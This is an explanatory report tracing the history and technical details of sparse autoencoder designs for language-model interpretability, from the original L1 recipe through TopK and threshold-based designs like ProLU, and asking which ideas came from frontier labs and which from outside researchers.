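# Who invented the improved sparse autoencoder designs: AI labs or outside researchers?

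## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what did the first ones get wrong?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a set of thousands or millions. Many of the parts have a meaning people can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internals of neural networks to work out how they compute their outputs. Researchers first tried SAEs on language models in 2022, and between 2023 and 2025 they replaced most of the original design. The best-known redesigns are TopK, Gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

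Some of these designs appeared in papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and others came from people who worked elsewhere. In this report, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Their models and money may have been needed to come up with the designs, or only to test them at full size. The answer depends on what each design changed in the original method and what resources its inventors had.

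### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents the current token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Most neurons, the individual entries in that list, have no single meaning, which makes them poor units to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

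The leading explanation is superposition. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. But if only a few features of the text are present at any moment, a network can represent thousands of features using directions that overlap slightly, with some interference between them. Each feature is then a pattern across many neurons, so nobody will find it by looking at neurons one at a time. Bricken and colleagues found a direction for Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this direction was active. Twenty-seven neurons had sizeable weights in the direction, and the neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

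There are more directions to recover than there are dimensions, and recovering them is possible only because so few are active at once. Signal-processing researchers had studied this problem for decades under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. The sparse autoencoder solves it approximately, with little computation.

### The basic recipe

The encoder takes an activation vector $x$, a list of $n$ numbers read from one place in the model, and computes the activations of $M$ latents, which are the autoencoder's units. The number of latents $M$, called the dictionary size or width, is usually much larger than $n$.

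$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

Here $b_{dec}$ is a learned vector of $n$ numbers that centres the data. The matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row per latent, and multiplying by that row measures how well the input matches the latent's pattern. The vector $b_{enc}$ raises or lowers each latent's score. ReLU turns negative scores into zero, so a latent with a score below zero is off. The decoder then rebuilds the input:

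$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a latent's direction, fixed at length one. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore $b_{dec}$ plus the direction of every active latent, multiplied by that latent's activation $f_i(x)$. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. This version comes from Bricken and colleagues and is written in the notation of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024). The columns have a fixed length because training could otherwise halve every activation and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

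Researchers use the L1 penalty as a substitute for L0, the average number of latents active on one token, which they want to keep low. L0 is a count, so it changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. The L1 penalty uses the sum of the activations, which does have a slope and usually falls when the count falls. Much of the later work on these designs deals with the problems this substitution causes.

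### How researchers compare designs

Reconstruction error tends to fall as L0 rises, because more active latents make it easier to copy the input closely. A single pair of L0 and error values is therefore weak evidence that one design is better than another. Researchers train each design at several levels of sparsity and plot error against L0. The lowest error at each L0 forms the reconstruction-sparsity frontier, and a better design has a lower curve.

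Even a small reconstruction error could remove something the model needs, so researchers also replace the real activations at one layer with the reconstruction, let the model finish running, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model. Perplexity, the exponential of the prediction loss, rose from 25 to 40. The loss therefore increased by about 0.47, which is a lot of lost information for one layer.

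Many papers turn the result into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{L_{SAE} - L_{original}}{L_{zero} - L_{original}}$$

where $L_{zero}$ is the loss after someone has set the activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for the autoencoder they studied most closely. The percentage can flatter. Zeroing the main stream of activations wrecks a model so thoroughly that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scored 98.2% on this kind of measure with a very large autoencoder for GPT-4. With the reconstruction in place, however, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

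Doing better on the frontier doesn't always make an autoencoder more useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything with one active latent per token, by keeping a latent for every possible input, and nobody would learn anything from it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a milder version of this problem in an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data with 3,200 known directions. Two of the later designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the trained dictionary. That is one setting with unusually even firing rates, and other designs and settings did better. Still, an "improved" design in a paper is usually one that does better on the frontier, which is weaker evidence that it finds the model's real features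 than the word suggests.

### Shrinkage

If an autoencoder has a single latent, an input's correct activation is 1, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1, then the loss at activation $f$ is $(1-f)^2 + f$. The loss is 1 both at $f = 1$, where the reconstruction is perfect but the penalty is 1, and at $f = 0$, where there is no penalty but the error is 1. Setting the derivative, $-2(1-f) + 1$, to zero gives $f = 1/2$, where the loss is $3/4$. Training therefore settles on half the correct value, even though the correct value would give a perfect reconstruction with the same number of latents.

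In general, if the correct activation is $t$, the best value is $t - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Every activation shrinks by the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger fraction of their value. With $\lambda = 1$, an activation that should be 10 becomes 9.5, and one that should be 0.4 becomes zero.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked out this argument and looked for the effect in Pythia-70M. Their autoencoders expanded 512 activations into 2,048 latents, of which roughly 13 to 80 were active on a token. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the originals. The one-latent calculation predicts that how often a latent fires should make no difference, but in their data frequency mattered a good deal. Statisticians had long known the core effect from the Lasso (least absolute shrinkage and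 selection operator), a regression method with the same penalty.

### Dead latents

ReLU has a slope of zero wherever its output is zero. A latent that is off for every input therefore receives no gradient from the loss, and ordinary training cannot revive it. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without activating. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents, and only about 12 million of them were alive.

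The problem with dead latents is mostly waste. They take up memory and computation, and they leave the autoencoder with a smaller dictionary than its nominal width. The problem appeared from the start, in both small and large experiments. When Cunningham and colleagues tried a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons on one type of layer, sometimes fewer than half of the latents were active enough to interpret. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents during training, the first of several such tricks.

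### Feature splitting and absorption

Widening a dictionary changes what its latents mean. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, they found three: one preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384, they found many more. This is called feature splitting, and they took it as a sign that larger dictionaries represent the same concepts in finer detail.

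Some splits surely reveal real distinctions, such as the one between kinds of base64, which nobody had thought to look for. But the loss can favour splitting even when there is nothing finer to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data with exactly two underlying clusters, where a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. A split is therefore weak evidence that the model itself represents the distinction.

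Absorption is worse, because it is hard to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named it in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Their standard example has a general feature, "starts with S", and a specific one, the word "short", which never occurs without the general one. Suppose the two features' directions are at right angles and each feature has strength 1. In the readable solution, two latents activate on "short", and the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. Alternatively, the "short" latent can point halfway between the two directions and represent both features with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is still perfect, the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$, and L0 falls from two to one. But the "starts with S" latent must then be inactive on "short".

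Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption on purpose, using four artificial features and an autoencoder with four latents. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they fired independently. When one feature could fire only alongside another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two features. The researchers then examined autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for its open-weight model Gemma 2 2B. One latent looked like a good detector of words beginning with S but did not respond to "short". A latent for the word "short" did respond, and it carried part of the "starts with S" direction. Removing that latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing it made no significant difference after the researchers had projected out its "starts with S" component.

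They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the width or sparsity did not get rid of it. Their evidence comes from a single spelling task, and Shi and colleagues note that the measured rates depend on thresholds set by hand. But the mechanism is general, so a latent that seems to track deception, for instance, might miss the cases that a more specific latent has taken over.

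The arithmetic also shows why replacing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption. The absorbing solution has a lower L0 as well as a lower L1, so any method that rewards sparsity rewards absorption too. The DeepMind autoencoders in the study did not use the L1 penalty, and they still absorbed features. The Matryoshka design addresses the problem in a different way. Chanin and colleagues identified a further problem with narrow dictionaries in *Feature Hedging* (2025). When there are too few latents, one latent blends several features that tend to occur together, so choosing a dictionary's width means trading this error against absorption.

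### The first autoencoders for language models

Researchers applied dictionary learning to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, before they applied sparse autoencoders to them. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted one dictionary to all 12 layers of BERT, an open-weight model from Google. One direction they found represented "left" in the sense of departing. They used an iterative solver, not a trained encoder, to search for the sparse combination of directions that best fitted each activation vector. Zeyu Yun was at UC Berkeley, and the co-authors divided their time among Berkeley, New York University and Facebook AI Research. Facebook AI Research was a large corporate lab but not one of the three frontier labs, and the work needed nothing private from it.

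The autoencoder came from Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, where Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, in 2022. They wanted a way to undo superposition, which Anthropic had recently described in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They generated artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained a one-layer autoencoder on them with an L1 penalty. To their slight surprise, the decoder columns closely matched the true directions over a wide range of penalty weights. This was stronger evidence than low error alone, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions. Results were much less clear on a small six-layer language model they had trained themselves.

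They published early so that others could build on the idea, but Conjecture did not release the code. Outsiders and Trenton Bricken at Anthropic therefore wrote their own versions, according to *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*.

The first full paper followed in September 2023. Three of its authors, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs, belonged to EleutherAI, an open research collective. Cunningham was also in MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors, and Ewart was at the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Robert Huben listed no affiliation. They worked mainly on two open-weight models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and a training run took less than an hour on a single GPU. Their latents scored higher on automated tests of interpretability than neurons or the output of older decomposition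 methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers.

Bricken and colleagues, all of whom worked at Anthropic, published on 4 October 2023. Their language model was tiny, with a single layer of 512 neurons, and was trained on a public dataset. But they had more staff, with two dozen authors, and more data, with 8 billion activation vectors against at most 50 million in the Cunningham paper. Their dictionaries had up to 131,072 latents. They credited Sharkey and colleagues for concentrating on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had been exploring as one of several approaches. Neel Nanda, an external researcher they had invited to comment, reproduced the core results on an open-source model.

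### What counts as inventing a design

The question of who invented a design runs together four events, which may be years apart and involve different people.

- A precursor is an earlier method from general machine learning that contains the core of the design.
- First use is the first public description of that idea in an autoencoder for language-model activations.
- A test at scale applies it to a frontier model, or to a dictionary with millions of latents.
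- Adoption comes when other researchers make it their usual choice.

Precursors of the basic recipe include the sparse coding that Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s. Bricken and colleagues also cite a sparse autoencoder that Subramanian and colleagues trained on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language software used to represent words. Conjecture was the first to use the recipe itself. Adoption began in 2023 with the Cunningham and Bricken papers, and Anthropic and OpenAI tested it at scale in 2024.

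This report credits each design to whoever used it first and names any precursor, even if someone else later tested the design at a larger scale. It lists authors under the employer they had when they did the work. Publication dates can miss earlier work inside labs. Anthropic was already exploring sparse autoencoders alongside other methods, and a lab may have had other ideas that it wrote up late or never wrote up.

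"Lab access" is also ambiguous. It can mean a job at a frontier lab, the weights of a closed frontier model, or a lab's computing power, and a person can have one without the others. A job brings colleagues and paid time. Closed weights let someone read the activations inside a model such as GPT-4, which a paying customer cannot do. Computing power makes very wide dictionaries possible. The Anthropic team in 2023 had the jobs, but they studied a toy model that a university group could have trained. Cunningham and colleagues used OpenAI credits to have GPT-4 describe their latents, and they thanked several OpenAI staff for discussions, but neither the credits nor the discussions gave them access to GPT-4's activations. Outside researchers who had a lab employee as a mentor or co-author count as a mixed team, since advice can matter as much as hardware.

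By these standards, the first recipe needed neither closed weights nor large compute, and the clearest thing it took from a frontier lab was a published theory. Bricken and colleagues expected the next stage to need much more compute. An autoencoder with 100 latents for every neuron, applied to one layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and they thought training it might cost more than training the language model itself. They wrote that much of the field's progress would then depend on engineering at scale, where the frontier labs had the experience.

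## Who invented the TopK autoencoder, and what did OpenAI add?

On 6 June 2024, OpenAI published work in which much of the difficulty was engineering, as the Anthropic team had predicted. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4, a closed frontier model. They used a design called TopK, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each token. In their abstract, they credit the k-sparse autoencoder, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey described in 2013.

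### The 2013 original

Makhzani and Frey were at the University of Toronto, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet. Other researchers were encouraging sparsity with various combinations of penalties, sampling steps and activation functions, which made it hard to tell how much sparsity itself contributed. Makhzani and Frey removed nearly everything except the sparsity. Their autoencoder computed a linear score for each hidden unit, kept the $k$ highest and set the rest to zero.

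They tested it on two public image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and NORB (photographs of toys), measuring how accurately a classifier could sort the images. The k-sparse autoencoder did better than denoising autoencoders (which learn to repair corrupted inputs), networks trained with dropout (which switches units off at random) and restricted Boltzmann machines (an older kind of network). They also noted that encoding was very fast, so the method suited problems too large for conventional sparse coding.

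The 2013 Toronto design already contained the whole TopK mechanism, but it took images as input and was meant for classification. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to apply it to the activations of language models.

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Gabriel Goh suggested TopK, Leo Gao ran most of the architecture experiments, and Tom Dupré la Tour trained two of the rival designs. Goh had already worked on a closely related idea in *Decoding The Thought Vector* (2016), which studied two image networks, one that generated faces and one that wrote captions. Goh rebuilt each network's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The directions for the face network included sunglasses, lighting and facial hair. The method, k-SVD, directly limits how many directions can be active, as TopK does. Gao and colleagues don't say whether this earlier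 work prompted the suggestion, but Goh clearly knew the older literature on sparse coding.

### How TopK works

In the notation used for the original recipe, the encoder and the loss are

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

The encoder scores every latent, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The decoder is the same as before. OpenAI's code also applies a ReLU in case one of the top $k$ scores is negative, but negative scores almost never appear there, and the ReLU made no visible difference to training.

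TopK removes L0 from the loss, so it no longer matters that L0 has no useful gradient. The $k$ selected latents receive gradients as usual, and the others receive none from that token's reconstruction error.

Suppose an autoencoder has four latents with directions at right angles, and the correct activations on some token are 3, 1, 0.2 and 0. The L1 penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every activation and stops at zero. The two methods then give these results:

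| Method | Activations | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.54 |
| L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 2.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 3 | 0.03 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.04 |
| TopK, $k = 3$ | 3, 1, 0.2, 0 | 3 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the L1 penalty removes the weak latent but also lowers each of the strong ones by 0.5. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the same two latents at full strength. Its loss doesn't push the first activation below 3, because the slope of $(3-f)^2$ is zero at $f = 3$. Weakening the L1 penalty reduces the shrinkage, but then the weak latent becomes active again. Because $\lambda$ controls both how many latents are active and how much they shrink, researchers cannot fix one problem without affecting the other.

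TopK also lets researchers set L0 directly by choosing $k$. On a second token with correct activations of 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0, the L1 method would activate no latents at $\lambda = 1$ and two at $\lambda = 0.2$. Its average L0 therefore depends on the data, and researchers have to train several autoencoders to find the $\lambda$ that gives the L0 they want. The drawback of TopK, which Gao and colleagues acknowledged, is that every token gets the same number of latents whether or not it needs them.

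They also looked for shrinkage in trained autoencoders. They froze the decoder and the set of active latents, then searched for the positive activations that would reconstruct each input best. In ReLU autoencoders the search tended to raise the activations, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down. In TopK autoencoders the changes were smaller and had no overall direction. Even after this correction, the ReLU autoencoders reconstructed inputs less well than the TopK ones. Shrinkage therefore explains only part of the difference, and the rest must come from the choice of active latents or the directions the decoder has learned.

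### How TopK compared with other designs

OpenAI compared TopK with the ReLU recipe and with two recent designs that address shrinkage in other ways, Google DeepMind's Gated and Glen Taggart's ProLU. Many of the experiments used GPT-2 small, whose weights OpenAI had publicly released in 2019. The autoencoders took its activations at layer 8 of 12 as input.

The model was publicly available, but the experiments were fairly large. For the ReLU baseline alone, Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates and five penalty weights, with eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens.

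With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK damaged the model's predictions less than any rival at the same L0. It also damaged them less than rivals with the same reconstruction error, so its errors seem to have had less effect on the predictions. With 32,768 latents, TopK had lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU but was only comparable to Gated. At an L0 of 128, its lead over ReLU grew as the dictionary widened.

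The model isn't named in the reconstruction error charts, but it was probably GPT-4. The errors run from about 0.4 to 0.6, which matches the paper's GPT-4 comparison and is well above the range for GPT-2 small. The team also repeated the prediction test on GPT-4 and got consistent results, though they were less confident in those runs.

A team may tune its preferred design more carefully than the designs it tests it against. Dead latents could have made the comparison unfair, but the other designs had about as few of them as TopK, or fewer. The TopK mechanism itself is also supported by the finding that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak penalty and applying TopK afterwards sometimes worked better than using a stronger penalty to reach the same L0. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found this independently.

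The team also tested whether the latents were easier to explain. For each latent in GPT-2 small, an automated method searched for short token patterns that predicted when it was active. At the same width and similar L0, the patterns for TopK latents caught more than 1.5 times as large a share of activations as those for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false alarms. One likely reason is that TopK sets weak activations to zero, and these often don't fit a latent's apparent meaning. Individual TopK latents were also generally better predictors on 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. Both tests favour features that are simple or that the researchers expected to find, so they are weak evidence about any more complicated features in a model.

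OpenAI's team chose TopK after it consistently beat the alternatives they tried in extensive small-scale tests, and only then launched the large GPT-4 run. The 2013 method and the weights of GPT-2 small were public, so an outside researcher could have tried TopK as soon as sparse autoencoders were used on language models in 2022. Someone at OpenAI thought of using it, and the team had the time and hardware to test it thoroughly. The team also exchanged ideas with people outside the company, and the paper thanks Taggart, Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda, among others, for discussions.

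### Multi-TopK

Nobody knows in advance which $k$ will give the most interpretable latents, so it would be convenient to train one autoencoder and choose $k$ later. Gao and colleagues found that lowering $k$ after training worked well. The strongest few latents gave a rough version of the input, and each additional latent improved it, which is called a progressive code. Raising $k$ slightly reduced the error a little further, as Makhzani and Frey had also observed, but raising it more made the error much worse. The latents just below the cut-off usually have positive scores too, but the loss did not account for what they would add on that token, so putting them back can spoil the reconstruction.

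Multi-TopK trains for more than one value at a time. The version they describe uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{k} + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}_{4k}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the error when the decoder uses the top $k$ latents. If $k$ is 32, the autoencoder reconstructs each input once from its top 32 latents and once from its top 128, and the second error counts for an eighth as much as the first. This was enough to give a progressive code at every value they tested. Users could also swap the fixed count for a fixed threshold after training, so that some tokens had more active latents than others, with no loss of reconstruction quality.

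Multi-TopK slightly raised the error at the original $k$, and the team advised training a separate autoencoder for each value of $k$ instead. Gao and colleagues dropped Multi-TopK from the version they published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They cited no precursor for it, so it appears to be OpenAI's own addition. It did not depend on GPT-4 either, since it only adds one term to the loss.

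### How error falls with width and $k$

Most of OpenAI's contribution was to measure how TopK autoencoders behave as they grow. On GPT-4, the reconstruction error after training had converged followed a joint scaling law, a formula that predicts the error from the number of latents $M$ and the number active $k$. With natural logarithms, it is equivalent to

$$L(M,k) = e^{\alpha}\, k^{\beta_k}\, M^{\beta_M + \gamma \ln k} + e^{\zeta}\, k^{\eta}$$

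where Gao and colleagues fitted $\alpha = -0.50$, $\beta_k = 0.26$, $\beta_M = -0.017$, $\gamma = -0.042$, $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$. They measured error on a scale where 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation.

The first part of the formula falls as the dictionary widens, but the second depends only on $k$. With $k = 32$ and 65,536 latents, the two parts are about 0.25 and 0.20, for a total error of 0.45. Widening the dictionary 256-fold, to 16 million latents, would cut the total by only a third, to about 0.30, although this extrapolates far beyond the widths in the fit. Width helps more when more latents are active. Doubling the dictionary cuts the first part by about 11% at $k = 32$ and by 16% at $k = 256$. The formula applies only when $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions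 in the activations.

The team had not expected the second part, since an arbitrarily large autoencoder can reconstruct anything perfectly. They suspect that some of a model's activity has little structure for a dictionary to capture. When they trained autoencoders on random noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations, error fell much more slowly with width than it did on the real activations (as width to the power of $-0.04$, compared with about $-0.26$). This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the leftover error in GPT-4 is noise. Some of it could be structure that a sum of a few directions cannot express.

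Wider dictionaries also need more tokens to converge. The number grew roughly as $M^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $M^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. If the compute per token grows in proportion to $M$, a dictionary ten times as wide takes about 40 to 45 times as much compute to train. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) separates the number of distinct activations from the total number shown in training, and estimates for each dictionary size where extra distinct activations stop helping much.

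Gao and colleagues also fitted a curve for the lowest error achievable with a given amount of training compute, without training to convergence. The fitted error is $0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$, where $C$ is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 18% of the error above 0.09. The team had doubts about this measure of progress, because a wider dictionary makes low error easier to reach.

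Researchers can use the joint law's form without access to GPT-4. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added two terms to it and fitted the result closely to TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents ($R^2$ of 0.978 on logarithmic scales). But only OpenAI could have measured the numbers in its own formula, because they describe GPT-4.

### The results that needed GPT-4

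Gao and colleagues state in a footnote that every result in the paper either looked qualitatively similar on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 models or came from only one of them. They did not sort the results into these groups, but their captions and appendices show where most results belong.

| Result | Models studied | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to predictions, compared with ReLU, ProLU and Gated | GPT-2 small, with less certain runs on GPT-4 | Open weights |
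| Reconstruction error, compared with the same designs | Unnamed, probably GPT-4 | Open weights would do for a similar test |
| Token patterns that explain latents | GPT-2 small | Open weights |
| Training tokens needed at each width | Both | Open weights for GPT-2 small |
| Joint law for width and $k$ | GPT-4 | Closed weights for these numbers |
| Width needed as the language model grows | GPT-4 family | Closed weights for a series of models |
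| Autoencoder with 16 million latents | GPT-4 | Closed weights and large compute |

OpenAI had a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training method, the smallest of which used about a millionth of GPT-4's training compute. The team trained autoencoders of various widths on each model, with $k$ fixed at 32. Autoencoders trained on larger models needed more latents to reach the same error and gained less from each increase in width. Frontier models are therefore likely to need much wider autoencoders than those that work well on small models.

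Outside researchers could test the same trend on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their test would cover a few hundredfold range in compute, while OpenAI's covered a millionfold range with a frontier model at the top.

OpenAI's largest TopK autoencoder had 16 million latents. The team trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations and split it into 512 pieces across their hardware. TopK makes such a split awkward because each piece can rank only its own latents, so the pieces must exchange candidates to find the overall top $k$. However, having so few active latents lets the software skip most of the decoder's multiplications. A simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes. The team also used an auxiliary loss and initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and only 7% of the latents were dead at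 the end of training.

Even so, OpenAI did not have enough compute to train this autoencoder to convergence, so its results are not the best that TopK could achieve at that width.

OpenAI also needed inside access to find that GPT-4, running on these reconstructions, did only as well as a model with 10% of its compute. The calculation depends on how loss falls with compute across similar models, which only OpenAI could measure for GPT-4. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, a modest rise in loss can match a large cut in compute. If ten times the compute lowered loss by 11%, for example, a reconstruction that raised loss by 12% would cancel that improvement. The gap is still serious for anyone hoping to account for all of GPT-4's behaviour. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, suggested that a full map of a frontier model's concepts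 might take billions or trillions of features.

Gao and colleagues found more complex latents in GPT-4 than in GPT-2 small. Some responded to the same concept in several languages, and others to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But when they looked at random examples of when latents were active, rather than only the strongest ones, a large share of the examples did not fit a single clear meaning, especially in GPT-4. They also trained the autoencoders on passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to bring out the model's most interesting behaviour.

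With the paper, OpenAI released its code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. For GPT-4, it released only a web page for browsing the latents and the texts that activated them. Other researchers could therefore use TopK immediately on models they could download, but could not check the GPT-4 results. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoder designs, includes TopK and ReLU autoencoders for the open-weight Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

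## Who replaced the L1 penalty with gates and thresholds?

TopK avoids shrinkage by fixing how many latents are active on every token. Another way to avoid it is to give each latent a minimum score. A latent keeps its full value if it scores above its minimum and otherwise stays off, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Two such designs appeared in April 2024, about six weeks before OpenAI published TopK. Glen Taggart, working alone, posted ProLU, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team released the Gated autoencoder within two days. The same team released JumpReLU in July. All three designs use a function that image researchers had published ten years earlier.

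### Thresholds before language models

The original encoder can already turn off latents with weak scores, because its bias can be negative. With a bias of −1, ReLU turns off every latent whose score is below 1, but the bias also subtracts 1 from the remaining scores. A threshold of 1 turns off the same latents without changing the remaining scores.

| Score | ReLU with a bias of −1 | Threshold of 1 |
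|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

Rescaling can't fix the middle column. Multiplying by 6 would turn 0.2 back into 1.2, but it would also turn 2 into 12 instead of the correct 3.

In *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (2014), Kishore Konda of Goethe University Frankfurt and Roland Memisevic and David Krueger of the University of Montreal noted that autoencoders for images tend to learn large negative biases. They traced this to each hidden unit having to determine both whether its direction is used in the reconstruction and how much of it is used. A negative bias helps with the selection but distorts the amount.

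Their remedy was to separate the jobs. A unit with score $z$ and threshold $\theta$ outputs

$$\begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They named this function TRec, for truncated rectified. They trained with squared error and no sparsity penalty, because the threshold kept most units off. They set the threshold themselves rather than having the network learn it. In most experiments it was 1 for every unit, which they admitted was unlikely to be the best value. After training, they dropped the threshold and used plain ReLU to turn pictures into features for a classifier.

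Konda and colleagues' best network reached 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 63.9% for a network that began from an autoencoder with an explicit penalty. They did not present their threshold function as wholly new, and pointed out that signal-processing researchers already knew a two-sided version as hard thresholding.

The name JumpReLU came five years later, from a different field. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, wanted to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a network misread them. All three worked in Berkeley, at the university or the International Computer Science Institute. They replaced each ReLU with the thresholded function and left the weights unchanged, so the method could be used on networks that other people had already deployed.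 The threshold suppresses small signals, which include much of what the attacker has added. A higher threshold gives more protection but loses some accuracy on ordinary images, so they chose the threshold by testing values on validation data.

One standard attack on CIFAR-10 then needed roughly three to seven times as much noise to fool a network nearly every time. In another test, accuracy under attack rose from 60% to 70% on a network already trained to resist attacks. The attacker in that test knew the original network but not the new threshold, which made the defence easier.

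Konda and colleagues had used the threshold during training and removed it afterwards, while Erichson and colleagues added it only after training. Neither group had to work out how to let each latent learn its own threshold, a problem Taggart and DeepMind later worked on.

### Repairing a trained autoencoder

Researchers working on language models turned to thresholds to address shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey, who had identified the problem in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, also tried to fix it. Wright did the work in the MATS programme with Lee Sharkey as mentor, and neither was at a frontier lab.

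Wright and Sharkey's fix starts with an autoencoder trained in the usual way. They add a multiplier to each latent between the encoder and the decoder, then adjust the multipliers in a second round of training without the L1 penalty. Because the penalty had been holding the activations down, training without it can scale them back up. The encoder has to stay frozen, because when they trained it too, far more latents became active and the autoencoder lost its sparsity.

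On Pythia-70M, the multipliers alone cut the reconstruction error by 6%. Retraining the decoder as well cut it by 9% and closed 24% of the perplexity gap between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. Most versions of the repair converged within 20 to 30 million tokens, much faster than the original training.

With the encoder frozen, the multipliers also can't undo the L1 penalty's influence on which pattern each latent detects and when it is active. To go further, researchers had to keep the penalty from distorting the autoencoder during training.

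### ProLU

Taggart (2024), in *ProLU*, posted on 23 April, put the threshold inside the autoencoder and let it learn. Taggart's complaint about the old encoder was the one the table above illustrates: once a latent has a nonzero bias, it can get the strength of a feature right at only one value. ProLU, for "proportional ReLU", uses the bias only to decide whether the latent is on. If $m$ is the score before the bias $b$, then

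$$\mathrm{ProLU}(m,b)=\begin{cases} m & \text{if } m>0 \text{ and } m+b>0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A bias of −1 therefore acts as a threshold of 1. This is almost the same function as TRec, but Taggart named two differences: each latent has its own threshold, and training can adjust it. One of the 2014 paper's authors playfully commented under the post that the activation function was ten years old.

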